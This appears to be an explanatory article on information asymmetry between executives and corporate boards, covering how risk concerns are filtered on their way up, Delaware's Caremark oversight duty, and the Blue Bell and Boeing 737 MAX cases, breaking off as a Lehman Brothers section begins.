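# Information asymmetry between executives and boards overseeing technical risk

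## Why boards depend on management for information about risk

Information asymmetry between executives and boards is the gap between what executives know about a company and what its directors know. A board of directors holds the final legal authority in a company. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy and large transactions, and oversees the risks that the business runs. Directors have very little first-hand knowledge to draw on for this work, and most of what they know about the company comes from the managers they oversee. When the risk is technical, as with a flight-control system or a bank's exposure to interest rates, few directors could find the problem themselves even if they had the time to look.

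Boards' dependence on management for information usually draws attention only after something has gone wrong. Investigators, judges and journalists have asked what Boeing's directors knew about the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, and what the directors of Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank knew about their companies' finances before they failed. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

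### How directors learn about the company

A typical board mixes executives with non-executive directors, who hold no management job in the company. Non-executives are the majority in the United States. In *The Role of Financial Reporting and Transparency in Corporate Governance*, a 2016 review of the research, Armstrong, Guay and colleagues cite a median of 67% outside directors at listed American firms between 1990 and 2004. These directors are chief executives of other companies, former politicians and regulators, university presidents and entrepreneurs. They bring broad experience and some independence from management, but they also have other jobs. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that nobody can realistically expect them to become as well informed as the executives.

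A board usually meets a handful of times a year, and in those meetings it must cover the accounts, pay, succession and acquisitions as well as risk. NC State ERM Initiative's *How to Effectively Report Key Risks to Board*, based on a survey of risk managers at large organisations, found that at most of them the full board receives an update on the top risks at least once a year. Over two-thirds also send such a report to the audit committee. If the full board is updated only once a year, a hazard that appears a month after one update may wait eleven months for the next scheduled one.

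Executives and their staff write the board's papers. The economist Michael Jensen, whom Armstrong and colleagues quote, observed in 1993 that the chief executive also almost always sets the agenda, and that this hinders even very able directors. Much regulation has followed, but the complaint persists. The accounting scholar Thomas Keusch, writing in INSEAD Knowledge, notes that companies do not typically invite their risk officers to board meetings, and that chief executives are "arguably selective" in what they share.

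Besides management, directors get some information from auditors, regulators, stock analysts and the press. Board Agenda's *How senior executives help boards form judgement* (2026), an interview study, describes boards that also form their views through committee work, site visits, informal conversations and repeated contact with executives below the top team. This broadens what directors know, but only to a limited extent when management chooses the sites and speakers.

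### One concern on its way up

In a hypothetical case, a test engineer finds that a sensor sometimes returns a false reading and that the control software acts on it. She writes to her manager that this could injure someone under certain conditions and that she would not ship the product. The manager, who knows the schedule and the sensor's history, forwards her note and adds that the fault appeared in 3 of 400 runs and that a fix is under study. The programme director lists the fault as amber in a table of forty open items rated green, amber or red. The head of engineering tells the chief executive that the programme has no red items, and the board paper describes the product as on schedule with a normal number of open technical questions.

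Nobody in this story lied, but each person had more to report than the next one up had time to read, so each shortened the report. The engineer's reason for worrying, the particular conditions under which the fault is dangerous, was left out early and never restored. This is an example of filtering, the loss or softening of information as it passes up through layers of management, whether or not anyone intends it.

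Softening is only one way a board can end up ignorant. There may be no channel for the information, because no committee covers the subject, no report on it is due, and no rule obliges anyone to tell the directors. Someone who knows the board would want the information may withhold it or give a false account. Or the concern may arrive intact and nobody acts, perhaps because it was on page 180, or because the chief executive gave an assurance and the chair moved on. *Keeping boards in the loop* (2019) examines this last problem. It draws on governance reviews at five organisations and traces boards' difficulty in processing what they receive to group dynamics and cognitive biases. Its author chose five clients whose reviews had already flagged board information as a weak point, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is.

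These distinctions matter because a remedy for one failure can be useless against another. A hotline does not help if the board ignores the reports it receives, and a longer risk report does not protect against an executive who misstates its contents. The failures are also hard to tell apart afterward. A softened paper and a dishonest one can have identical wording and differ only in what the writer knew and meant, which investigators have to reconstruct from emails and the memories of people who have a lot to lose.

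### What silence is worth

Directors who hear of no serious concerns can't safely assume that there are none. Suppose, for illustration, that four layers of management stand between the engineer and the board, and that each passes on 70% of the serious concerns that reach it. The board would hear only 0.7^4, or 24%, of the engineer's serious concerns, even though a manager who passes on 70% may well think of himself as open.

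This example assumes that the board initially sees a 10% chance of a serious defect in a product, that every such defect prompts a concern at the bottom of the organization, and that there are no false alarms. Out of 1,000 products, 100 are defective, and the board hears of about 24 of them. It hears nothing about the other 76 or the 900 sound products, so 7.8% of the 976 products it hears nothing about are defective. A year without reported concerns should therefore lower the directors' estimate only from 10% to 7.8%.

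If a second channel catches half of all concerns and works independently of the management line, it picks up 38 of the 76 that the management line lost. Then 62% of concerns reach the board, and a board that hears nothing can lower its estimate of the chance of a defect to about 4.1% (38 in 938).

The size of the improvement depends on the second channel being independent of the management line. If the second channel still catches half of all concerns, but that half includes every concern the management line would have carried anyway, only 50% arrive. If it fails whenever the management line fails, because the same executive reads both sets of reports or because engineers who fear their manager do not trust the hotline either, it adds nothing. The board is then back at 24% and 7.8%, and is worse off in one respect, because its members now believe they have two channels.

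| Arrangement | Serious concerns that reach the board | Chance of a defect after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers, each passing on 70% | 24% | 7.8% |
| Two layers, each passing on 70% | 49% | 5.4% |
| Four layers plus an independent channel that catches half | 62% | 4.1% |
| The same two channels with the greatest possible overlap | 50% | 5.3% |
| A second channel that fails whenever the first one does | 24% | 7.8% |

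Real managers filter some kinds of information more than others. They probably pass on a laboratory result more reliably than a hunch, and they may filter most heavily the news that reflects badly on them. The 70% is also an unsupported assumption, and it doesn't explain why anyone near the top would hold information back.

### The chief executive's trade-off

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) offers one explanation of why the chief executive, the last layer of management before the board, might withhold information. The chief executive likes the board's advice, which makes the company more valuable and leaves the decision with him, but dislikes its monitoring, which may take the decision away. The board does both better when it is well informed, so disclosing information gets him better advice but also exposes him to closer monitoring. The final version of the paper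 appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007.

In the model, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be, on a scale I from 0 to 1. A more independent board finds it easier to oppose the chief executive. The company must then pick one project. The chief executive knows which set of projects is worth looking at. With probability c the board does not, so c measures the information asymmetry. Directors have time to investigate only one set, and their expertise is wasted if nobody points them to the right one. The chief executive decides whether to tell them. The board then decides how hard to monitor, which here means how likely it is to take over the choice of project. If it does not take over, it advises the chief executive, who chooses.

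His preferred project differs from the shareholders' by a bias g, and he puts a value b on staying in control. Write V₀ for the uncertainty about the best project when the board advises in ignorance, and V₁ for the smaller uncertainty left after informed advice. (V₁ is above zero because directors who know of his bias shade their advice to steer him.) An uninformed board takes over with probability I·g², an informed one with probability I·(V₁ + g²). Telling the board thus raises the chance of losing control by I·V₁, and the chief executive tells it only if

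(V₀ − V₁) + I·V₁·(V₁ − b) ≥ 0.

The first bracket is his gain from better advice. The rest is the added chance of a takeover multiplied by its value to him, V₁ − b. He gains V₁ because an informed board chooses accurately, but he loses b. If b is larger than V₁, the sum falls as independence rises, so he discloses only up to a cut-off level of independence, I′ = (V₀ − V₁) / (V₁·(b − V₁)).

If the chief executive cares little about control, shareholders can have both a fully independent board and full disclosure. If he cares more, they may do better to limit the board's independence to the cut-off, which gives them the "friendly" board of the title. If he cares very much, getting him to share information may require giving up too much independence, and shareholders do better with a fully independent board that he tells nothing. That last option disappears once c is high enough, because a board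 that knows almost nothing can neither monitor nor advise usefully. The argument for a less intrusive board is therefore strongest where directors are least able to find things out for themselves. This counts against responding to a technical disaster only by appointing more independent directors.

The economist Bengt Holmström, whom Armstrong and colleagues also quote, similarly argues, without a mathematical model, that management withholds the most important information from a board that is too inquisitive. But he adds that a chief executive has reason to keep directors informed, because an ignorant board may react to bad news by firing the chief executive capriciously.

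The model applies only partly to technical risk. Its chief executive can stay silent but cannot lie, and he has no layers of management beneath him. A more serious limitation is that he shares information because he wants advice on which project to choose. If he reports a faulty sensor, he may expect only interference from a director who is a former politician, not useful advice. In the model's terms, V₀ − V₁ is then close to zero, the cut-off falls to zero with it, and a friendly board learns hardly more from him than a hostile one. The theory is therefore less persuasive on hazards than on strategy, where the board's advice is worth more to him.

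Adams and Ferreira consider splitting the board's roles, as some European countries do with two separate boards. The chief executive confides in a management board that only advises, while a supervisory board does the monitoring. Shareholders can then make the supervisory board as independent as they like without losing any advice. The supervisors often know less, however, because the model assumes that the advisers do not pass on what they hear. A committee of a single board, such as the audit committee, can play a similar part. Adams and Ferreira also consider lowering c directly. They expected that laws making executives certify the accounts would give boards more hard information, so that boards would intervene more readily and friendliness would matter less. They write that independence without better access to information "is not sufficient to improve governance."

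They also concede that it would be hard to test how much managers share with their boards. Adams (2009) later asked directors about this in a large survey and found that directors differ in how they see their two roles, whereas the model has one board with one view of its job.

### What boards receive

There is limited evidence about what information directors receive. Companies do not publish their board papers, and Slagmulder (2022) notes in *Insights from the Boardroom* that little is known about how boards oversee risk as a group.

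*The Importance of Directors' Information Access*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, is one of the few studies to examine directly what companies tell their boards about risk, using proprietary data. Boards in the study received more frequent and more comprehensive internal risk information when more of their members were independent and when the chair was a non-executive, an arrangement that gives outsiders more say over the agenda. Fuller risk reporting was associated with lower risk and better company performance later. The association was stronger where stock analysts also followed the company closely, so that directors could compare internal information with outside information.

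This finding can be reconciled with Adams and Ferreira's model, in which independent boards risk hearing less. The INSEAD data cover formal reports, which an independent board can demand, whereas the model concerns what a chief executive volunteers. A board may well receive more reports while the chief executive becomes less candid, and a count of reports and topics would not show the loss of candour. Nor do the results show that the reports made companies safer. Well-run companies may report more and fail less for reasons unrelated to the board.

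Ittner and Keusch (2015), in *The Influence of Board of Directors' Risk Oversight on Risk Management Maturity*, surveyed 297 listed companies in 28 countries. Boards were least involved in risk oversight where nobody had formally assigned it to them, and most involved where both the full board and its committees had written responsibilities. Boards that left the whole task to committees were less involved than those that kept it with the full board. A dedicated risk committee made no detectable difference. Companies with more involved boards had more developed risk management, and those companies had less volatile share prices and fewer extreme losses. Board oversight had no direct relation to those outcomes, so any benefit came through the company's risk management. This makes sense, since a board that depends on management can hardly get better information than the company itself collects.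 These findings are correlations and rely on companies' descriptions of themselves.

In EY's *Remaking risk oversight* (2026), only 15% of directors named the quality of management reporting as a gap in risk oversight, while 44% named scenario planning and stress testing. Directors were less satisfied in the *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) from NACD, the American association of corporate directors. They wanted reporting that looks further ahead, and the survey found gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need. Both results deserve some caution because directors can judge only the reports they receive. A director whose executives leave out the most serious problems may give the same survey answer as one whose executives report everything.

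### The argument that boards need the gap

In an article for Board Agenda, Niamh Brennan, Collette Kirwan and John Redmond argue, contrary to most of this discussion, that most boards work well partly because managers know more than non-executives. They accept that some governance failures arise because managers deliberately withhold information. But in their view non-executives contribute by questioning, and if they knew everything that managers know, they could answer every important question themselves. Explaining the business to people who do not run it also makes managers put into words what they would otherwise leave unspoken. The three call this the "information asymmetry paradox", and *Accountability processes in boardrooms* (Brennan, Kirwan and Redmond, 2016) presents this gap in knowledge as a necessary condition for effective boards.

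One explanation for boards' dependence on management is that managers and directors have different kinds of knowledge. Managers' knowledge is largely tacit. It comes from direct experience, and much of it is hard to write down. Directors have explicit, second-hand knowledge from papers and presentations. The difference is like that between driving in rush hour and reading the rules of the road. On this view, no amount of paperwork can give directors managers' tacit knowledge, so they could not meet a demand to know as much as managers.

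The paper is right about parity, and its argument is a useful corrective to the idea that a longer board pack will solve the problem. But any given gap may still be harmful. The paper presents a conceptual model and has no measurements of boards that know more or less. Much of what matters in technical risk is also not tacit. The engineer may be unable to pass on a feel for the sensor, but can still report a test result in one sentence, such as "3 of 400 runs, and it could injure someone." Directors need some hint of a problem before they can ask a good question, and filtering removes hints.

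In *Boards in Information Governance*, the law professors Faith Stevelman and Sarah Haan criticise a tradition of corporate theory that presumes directors to be "informationally captured and largely passive". In their view, a board should take charge of the company's reporting systems and help decide what the company measures and who is told about it. It is unclear whether directors with other jobs can do this, but Delaware law already requires them to attempt a modest version of it.

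### What Delaware law asks of directors

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, and its courts have written most of the law on directors' duties. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers, employees and board committees, or on outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. The law thus treats the board's dependence on management as normal, and does not require a director to check an engineer's data herself.

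The Caremark duty, named after a 1996 Delaware Court of Chancery decision, counterbalances boards' dependence on management. It requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system that reports risk to them, and not to knowingly ignore what it shows. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach the duty if they completely fail to put any reporting system in place, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Red flags matter for the second kind of breach. A red flag is a warning that reaches directors and signals illegality or serious harm clearly enough that they must act. For either kind of breach, the plaintiff must show bad faith, not just carelessness. The 1996 court called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporation law on which to win.

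The leading modern case is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which concerns Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that makes little besides ice cream. In early 2015, the company suffered an outbreak of the bacterium listeria. Three people died, the company recalled every product, and a stockholder sued its executives and directors. Chief Justice Strine's opinion (2019) takes its facts from the stockholder's complaint and the board minutes the stockholder had obtained. At that stage the court had to draw every fair inference in the stockholder's favour, so these facts are allegations, not findings.

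According to the complaint, Blue Bell had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. An outside laboratory reported presumptive positives from the Oklahoma plant on 20 and 24 January 2014. The board met on 29 January, and the minutes do not mention them. The April minutes record a brief discussion of plant operations and "a good report" from a Texas environmental regulator. In September Greg Bridges, the vice president of operations, told the directors that a sanitation audit had gone well. On 19 February 2015, six days after the company learned of positive tests by the Texas health department, the board met and again did not discuss listeria. It first did so on 25 February, two days after a limited recall began.

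So the favourable news reached the board, but the test results got no further than management. If each of the ten positive tests had an independent 24% chance of reaching the board, as in the illustrative arithmetic above, the chance of none getting there would be about 6%. It is more likely that none reached the directors because all ten had to pass through the same few executives. Paul Kruse was both chief executive and, from 2014, chairman. When the board voted in February 2016 to separate the two posts, he threatened to resign as chief executive, and all but two of the directors voted to recombine them.

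The Court of Chancery had dismissed the suit, noting that Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, government inspections and outside audits, and that its managers regularly reported to the board on operations. It thought the stockholder was really complaining that the controls had worked badly, which the Caremark duty does not cover. The Supreme Court reversed because the duty concerns the board's own conduct, and the manuals and inspections were evidence only of management's. The stockholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no protocol that required managers to report on it. General discussion of operations was not enough. Managers at any company discuss some operational matter at every board meeting, and if that satisfied the Caremark duty, Strine wrote, the duty would be "a chimera". Food safety at a company with one product was "essential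 and mission critical", and the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it. The court let the stockholder proceed to discovery without deciding whether his allegations were true or whether anyone had hidden the tests on purpose.

The legal standard for directors remains low. They must try to set up a reporting system, but courts do not judge whether it is a good one. In the dismissals that Strine lists, boards avoided liability because some reporting system existed, despite $50 million in penalties under bank secrecy law, deaths and injuries among General Motors' customers, and billions in subprime losses at Citigroup. In a 2017 case, it was enough that the board had relied on periodic reports from officers to oversee coal ash ponds. The court even dismissed *Desimone v. Barrows* (2007), although management had intentionally kept information about backdated stock options from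 the audit committee.

Of the four kinds of failure, the Caremark duty covers boards that have no channel for information about risk and boards that knowingly fail to act on a warning. It mostly doesn't cover cases where executives soften or withhold information, because directors can argue in their defence that they were misled. This also affects the court record, since stockholders suing directors have every reason to plead that no system existed or that directors ignored red flags, and little reason to plead that executives deceived them, while directors have the opposite incentive.

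*Marchand* also left some room for argument about which risks count, though the answer was obvious at a company with one product. Delaware lawyers now use "mission-critical" to describe a risk so central to the business that the board must make a good-faith effort to monitor it. The Court of Chancery later applied the idea to aircraft safety at Boeing.

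## Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes, 2011 to 2019

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, grounded the model on 13 March 2019 for 20 months.

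Stockholders sued Boeing's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, alleging that they had breached their Caremark duty to monitor safety. On 7 September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claim to proceed. Her opinion describes what information reached Boeing's board and when, but as in *Marchand*, these facts are the stockholders' allegations, which she accepted only to decide the motion to dismiss. The parties settled before the stockholders had to prove them. She explained in *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022) that her decision "did not conclude the directors were in fact liable".

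The stockholders had obtained about 44,100 documents, more than 630,000 pages in all, under a Delaware law that lets stockholders inspect certain company records before they sue. The documents included board minutes and executives' emails. Zurn thought it reasonable, at that stage, to infer that if evidence in the directors' favour did not appear in these documents, it did not exist. The law firm Weil Gotshal, in a memorandum on the decision, warned boards that plaintiffs will argue "that what isn't documented didn't happen". Much of the account below depends on this inference, even though the documents would not show a phone call that nobody noted down.

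### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX was an updated version of an old design, with larger engines mounted further forward, which tended to pitch the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, the software moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

MCAS took the angle of attack from a small vane on the side of the fuselage. The aircraft had two vanes, but the software read only one on each flight. If that vane gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it. If the software had compared the two readings, it could have detected the disagreement and stayed off.

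New York State's comptroller and a Colorado pension association for police and firefighters led the suit. Their original *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2020) alleged that Boeing made MCAS far more powerful after the FAA approved an earlier version, skipped the required failure analysis of the new one, and did not tell airlines or pilots that the software existed.

One faulty sensor could cause the MCAS software to push the aircraft into a dive, and the pilots did not know it existed. The engineering is complicated, but directors without technical training could have understood this danger if anyone had explained it to them in writing.

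### No route to the board

In 2011 Boeing's board chose to update the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. According to the stockholders, safety played no part in the decision. They also quote John Biggs, a director who retired that year, as saying the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

From then until August 2019 the board had five standing committees, for audit, finance, compensation, special programmes and governance. No committee's charter mentioned airplane safety. The audit committee was the natural one to oversee it, since its charter covered risk oversight, but the annual enterprise risk review it received centred on production and finance. Commercial aircraft brought in about $58 billion of Boeing's $94 billion revenue in 2017. Zurn treated their safety as mission-critical, as the Delaware Supreme Court had treated food safety at Blue Bell.

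The full board could have overseen safety without a committee, but on the facts Zurn accepted, it had no schedule for discussing safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers reported when they chose to, mostly on operations and strategy, and mentioned safety in passing. Zurn called these reports "one-sided at best and false at worst". When safety came up, she wrote, the board "passively accepted management's assurances and opinions".

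Zurn contrasted Boeing with six airlines, including Southwest, Delta and United, whose boards had safety committees or similar controls. The comparison is imperfect because none of the six builds aircraft. Still, Southwest and JetBlue had set up their committees in 2009, so the idea was familiar to Boeing's customers. One of Boeing's directors, Lawrence Kellner, had also run Continental Airlines.

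Boeing handled safety concerns below the board, through an internal panel called the Safety Review Board. According to the 2020 complaint, an employee who believed she had found a safety problem could write a report, which she or her supervisor then presented to the panel. The panel decided whether the evidence was enough to classify the problem as a "Safety Issue". It had no link to the directors, so even a problem classified this way had no set route to them. The directors did not learn that the panel existed until 2019, after the FAA had grounded the aircraft.

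The classification also mattered inside the company. Shortly after the Lion Air crash, Southwest's chief operating officer protested that Boeing had sold a safety feature, an alert that tells pilots when an angle sensor may be wrong, as an optional extra. Boeing concluded internally that the alert was not a safety issue and, according to the complaint, nobody reported that decision to upper-level management. If so, the chief executive could not have told the board about the decision, even if he had shared everything he knew.

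FAA approval, which every new aircraft needs, was a poor second source of information for Boeing's directors because the FAA delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. The complaint puts the delegated share at 90% in 2013 and over 95% by 2018, and by March 2016 it included the safety certification of the 737 MAX's flight controls. If Boeing's engineers misjudged a hazard, the regulator was likely to receive the same misjudgement.

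The stockholders also argued that earlier accidents should have prompted the board to act. In 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 for about three months because of battery fires. In 2014 federal investigators partly blamed the fatal crash of a 777 at San Francisco on Boeing's inadequate explanation of its automated controls. That failing resembles the company's later silence about MCAS. Directors did ask about the 787's batteries at their meetings, so they could question managers about a known technical fault. But they set up no regular reporting through which they might have learned of the next fault before an accident. Zurn's ruling on red flags concerned the Lion Air crash, not these earlier events.

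### Two warnings in the summer of 2018

Ed Pierson was a general manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the 737 MAX. In June 2018, four months before the Lion Air crash, he wrote to Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme, that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing airplane. He wrote that workers were exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading them to bypass established procedures. He asked Campbell to stop the production line.

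When the two met, Pierson said he had seen the military shut down larger operations for less. Campbell answered that the military isn't a profit-making organisation. Pierson retired soon afterwards. Zurn accepted, for the purposes of her ruling, that the directors knew nothing of whistleblower complaints about safety at the plant.

Pierson's plainly worded warning reached a senior manager intact but went no further. It concerned how Boeing assembled the aircraft, so a board that heard it would have had a reason to inspect the factory but would have learned nothing about how the MCAS software worked.

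In July the test and evaluation department wrote a letter raising concerns about production schedule pressure on the 737 MAX programme. An employee relations director forwarded it to Greg Hyslop, Boeing's chief engineer, who was responsible for the safety and technical integrity of Boeing's products and reported to the chief executive. The director wrongly described the letter as mainly a request about pay.

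The stockholders call this description a mischaracterisation. It is the clearest example of filtering in the case, though it may not have been dishonest. Employee relations departments deal with pay, and a letter about overwork may well ask for money. Someone summarising it for a busy engineer may have picked out the part that called for a decision. But a reader who expects a pay dispute has little reason to look for a safety warning.

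Employees may never have reported other concerns. In a letter about their committee's investigation of the 737 MAX, Congressmen DeFazio and Larsen cite an internal Boeing survey from November 2016 in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The question was about pressure, not technical defects, but people who are afraid to report pressure may also keep quiet about defects. Boeing had no system for employees to bring safety concerns to the directors without going through their managers.

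Before the Lion Air crash, the directors missed information mostly because Boeing had no channel for reporting it to them. Even if Hyslop had read the letter as its writers intended, no rule would have required him to tell the board, and no meeting was set aside for safety. The directors could have changed that by asking for a regular safety report.

### What directors heard in November 2018

Dennis Muilenburg was both chief executive and chairman, so he briefed the directors on the Lion Air crash and also chaired their meetings. The documents contain no sign that any director asked him about the crash in the first week. The directors heard from him on 5 November, seven days after it happened. Over the following days, airlines and the public learned a good deal about the cause.

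| Date in 2018 | What airlines or the public learned | What directors received from Muilenburg |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | – | A half-page email |
| 6 November | Boeing gives pilots guidance | – |
| 7 November | The FAA issues an emergency directive about false sensor readings | – |
| 10 November | Boeing describes MCAS to all 737 MAX operators | – |
| 12 November | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that Boeing concealed defects | – |
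| 13 November | – | A memo calling the press report "categorically false" |
| 23 November | – | An "optional" call about the crash |

The 5 November email to directors described how the official investigations would proceed. Zurn noted that it did not mention MCAS, the lack of a backup for a faulty sensor, the missing alert or any instructions for pilots. Three days after the opinion, the directors' lawyers responded in the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* (2021) that the aircraft was under water off Indonesia, that Boeing depended on the Indonesian authorities for data, and that the omitted details "were only emerging or not known at the time".

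This defence is fair on the cause of the crash but weaker on the design of the aircraft. Boeing's engineers knew without examining the wreckage that MCAS existed and relied on one sensor. The company sent guidance to pilots the day after Muilenburg wrote to the board, and the FAA issued a directive a day later. The directive drew on Boeing's analysis and warned that a false reading from one sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and possibly a crash. People at Boeing were therefore probably well into that analysis when Muilenburg wrote to the board. No court has decided how much of it he knew.

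The memo of 13 November is harder to attribute to a lack of information. The day before, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported what Zurn described as "serious engineering defects that were concealed from regulators and pilots". Muilenburg told the directors that the report was categorically false. By then management knew that Boeing had sent operators a description of MCAS after the crash, three days before the memo. According to the stockholders, Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about the software before that. The denial is easiest to defend if it meant only that nobody had deliberately hidden anything. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Department of Justice, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but that admission does not establish what Muilenburg knew in 2018.

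After the omission of 5 November, a director who relied only on the email would not have known there was anything to ask about. The denial of 13 November left the directors with two contradictory accounts, and the newspaper's was partly right. Zurn inferred from the documents that the directors did not question management's version.

The stockholders and the directors describe the event of 23 November, the day after Thanksgiving, very differently, though both descriptions may be accurate. The stockholders describe an optional call. The directors describe a special board meeting "devoted solely to the topic of the Lion Air accident", at which they heard that both Boeing's engineers and the FAA had determined that the aircraft remained safe to fly.

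The FAA's view gave the directors reason for confidence, since the regulator could have grounded the aircraft and had not. But the directors heard the engineers' conclusion from Muilenburg and others, and the executives who led engineering and safety in the commercial aircraft division did not present to the board until April 2019. Until then, the directors had no easy way to find out how confident the engineers were or whether any of them disagreed.

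### Questions the board did not ask

By mid-November, any director who had read the FAA's directive and the newspapers could have asked management why the software relied on one sensor, why nobody had told the pilots about it, and what made the aircraft safe to fly until Boeing had a fix. Weil Gotshal reports that Zurn found no evidence in the documents that any director sought or received written information about Boeing's dealings with the FAA, how the company had obtained certification, how much training pilots needed, or airplane safety in general.

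The crash first appeared on the board's formal agenda at its regular December meeting, for which the materials dealt with restoring profitability and efficiency. The audit committee considered the crash during parts of five-minute slots on the supply chain, factory disruption and legal matters. A court reading only the agenda can't tell whether those discussions ran over, but even longer discussions under those headings would not have been about safety. That same month, according to the 2020 complaint, the board awarded Muilenburg more than $31 million, the highest pay of his tenure.

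Over the winter the directors received monthly reports on production and costs, and updates on Boeing's image and the crash's effect on deliveries. Nobody had asked for the reports or updates to cover the safety of the aircraft.

In February 2019 the board postponed an internal investigation until the regulators had finished theirs. The directors considered whether to find out more and chose to wait, so filtering does not explain this decision. They may have had good reasons, since a company facing several official inquiries might reasonably hesitate to start its own. Boeing had blacked out its lawyers' advice in the documents it handed over, and Joel Friedlander, who represented the stockholders, conceded at the Court of Chancery's settlement hearing that his side did not know why Boeing had not investigated. But the directors could have delayed an inquiry into the causes of the Lion Air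 crash and still asked that month for an independent opinion on whether the remaining aircraft were safe.

The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed on 10 March. The directors say that they learned of MCAS's possible role on the evening of 12 March, met the next morning and recommended grounding the fleet. The FAA grounded it the same day. Acting within hours of hearing something specific supports the directors' claim that they took safety seriously. But regulators in China and Europe had already grounded the aircraft, and the press had been reporting on MCAS's role in the Lion Air crash since November. The directors responded very differently to similar information after the second crash in 132 days, when management's assurances carried less weight.

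Only in April 2019 did the board set aside time in its schedule to discuss airplane safety.

### The directors' objection

The directors objected mainly that Zurn's opinion presented a "partial record" as proven fact. She had stated that the board "publicly lied" about how it monitored the 737 MAX, and that the stockholders' evidence supported "an explicit finding" that directors knew they were failing in their duty. The directors argued in their motion for clarification that a court may not make such findings on a motion to dismiss, and asked her to say that she had ruled only on whether the stockholders had alleged enough. They said the complete interview transcripts and the testimony of those involved would show that the board had overseen safety extensively and in good faith. Directors say much of what they say to each other and to management in person or by phone, so testimony might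 well have added to the record.

Some of the dispute is about what David Calhoun, then the lead director, told journalists in 2019. The stockholders alleged that he had falsely claimed that the board met within 24 hours of the Lion Air crash. In the transcript that the directors quote, the interviewer asks whether it was 24 or 36 hours, and Calhoun replies that he can't give the hours but that it was "very, very quickly". He is describing a briefing from Muilenburg, not a meeting. The directors seem to be right about his words, but the earliest briefing in the documents is the email of 5 November, a week after the crash, which hardly fits "very, very quickly". The directors replied that further evidence might show earlier contacts.

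The other important document is a March 2019 email to Calhoun from Arthur Collins, a director who had once run the medical device company Medtronic. Collins proposed spending an entire two-day board meeting reviewing quality at Boeing. Zurn took the email as confirmation, in the directors' own words, that they knew the board should have had ways to receive and consider safety information.

The directors pointed to other passages in which Collins wrote of the board's "unwavering commitment to quality and safety" and said he did not believe Boeing had a systemic quality problem. They also warned that no director will suggest improvements after an accident if a court may later treat the suggestion as evidence of bad faith. Their reading of the email is at least as natural as Zurn's. A proposal in March 2019 to look closely at quality implies that the board had not looked closely enough before,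 but a director could conclude this after two crashes without having known it earlier.

The objection is weaker against the stockholders' claims about structure. Testimony might reveal unrecorded phone calls, but it could not change the committees' charters or the agendas of past meetings, which did not include airplane safety.

### A settlement without a trial

The two sides reached a settlement in principle on 6 October 2021, a month after the opinion, and Zurn approved it on 23 February 2022. The directors' insurers agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million, and the company agreed to change its governance. The directors paid nothing themselves and denied any wrongdoing. (A later suit against Boeing directors has the same case name. Zurn dismissed that one in August 2026, as Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley report.)

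The settlement was the largest recovery in a Caremark case in Delaware, but it was only about 1% of what the crashes had cost Boeing. In 2020 the company put those costs at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion related to litigation. The size of the payment is a poor measure of how much the directors were to blame, because their insurance covered at most $550 million, and Friedlander told the court that even Muilenburg, the defendant against whom damages would be easiest to prove, probably could not pay more than the settlement amount after a trial.

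There was plenty of evidence that the board had no system for monitoring safety before the Lion Air crash, but Friedlander expected it to be very difficult to win damages for that failure. The stockholders would have had to show that directors had acted in bad faith and that a proper system would have caught the defect before Boeing built and sold the aircraft.

He thought the claim about the months between the crashes was stronger, because by then the directors knew about a fatal accident and at least one of them should have seen the need for closer oversight and for grounding the aircraft. But the damages would have been far smaller, because Boeing would have had to ground and repair the fleet anyway.

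One stockholder, Walter Ryan, objected that the settlement did not connect the board with people who had flown the aircraft or its simulator, and he wanted a pilot on the board. His lawyer, Clinton Krislov, argued that someone who does the work explains it better than people "three levels upward who are relating what they have heard". He claimed that the crashes would not have happened if the board had received regular reports from such a person. No one can know that, because the pilot would have had to recognise the danger in MCAS, and the directors would have had to act on the warning over management's objections. Zurn pointed out that the Caremark duty does not require directors to have technical expertise.

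The settlement left open whether executives had deliberately kept information from the board. Zurn had dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the stockholders had not shown they could bring those claims without first asking the board to do so. Muilenburg remained a defendant only because he was also a director. Friedlander told the court he did not know what directors had been told orally after the Lion Air crash, or how they and the executives would have testified about it.

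## Lehman Brothers, 2007 to 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, in what was then the largest filing in history. It held about $700 billion of assets on roughly $25 billion of capital, and it borrowed more than $200 billion a day in short-term loans to fund them. It therefore needed its lenders' continued trust to stay in business.

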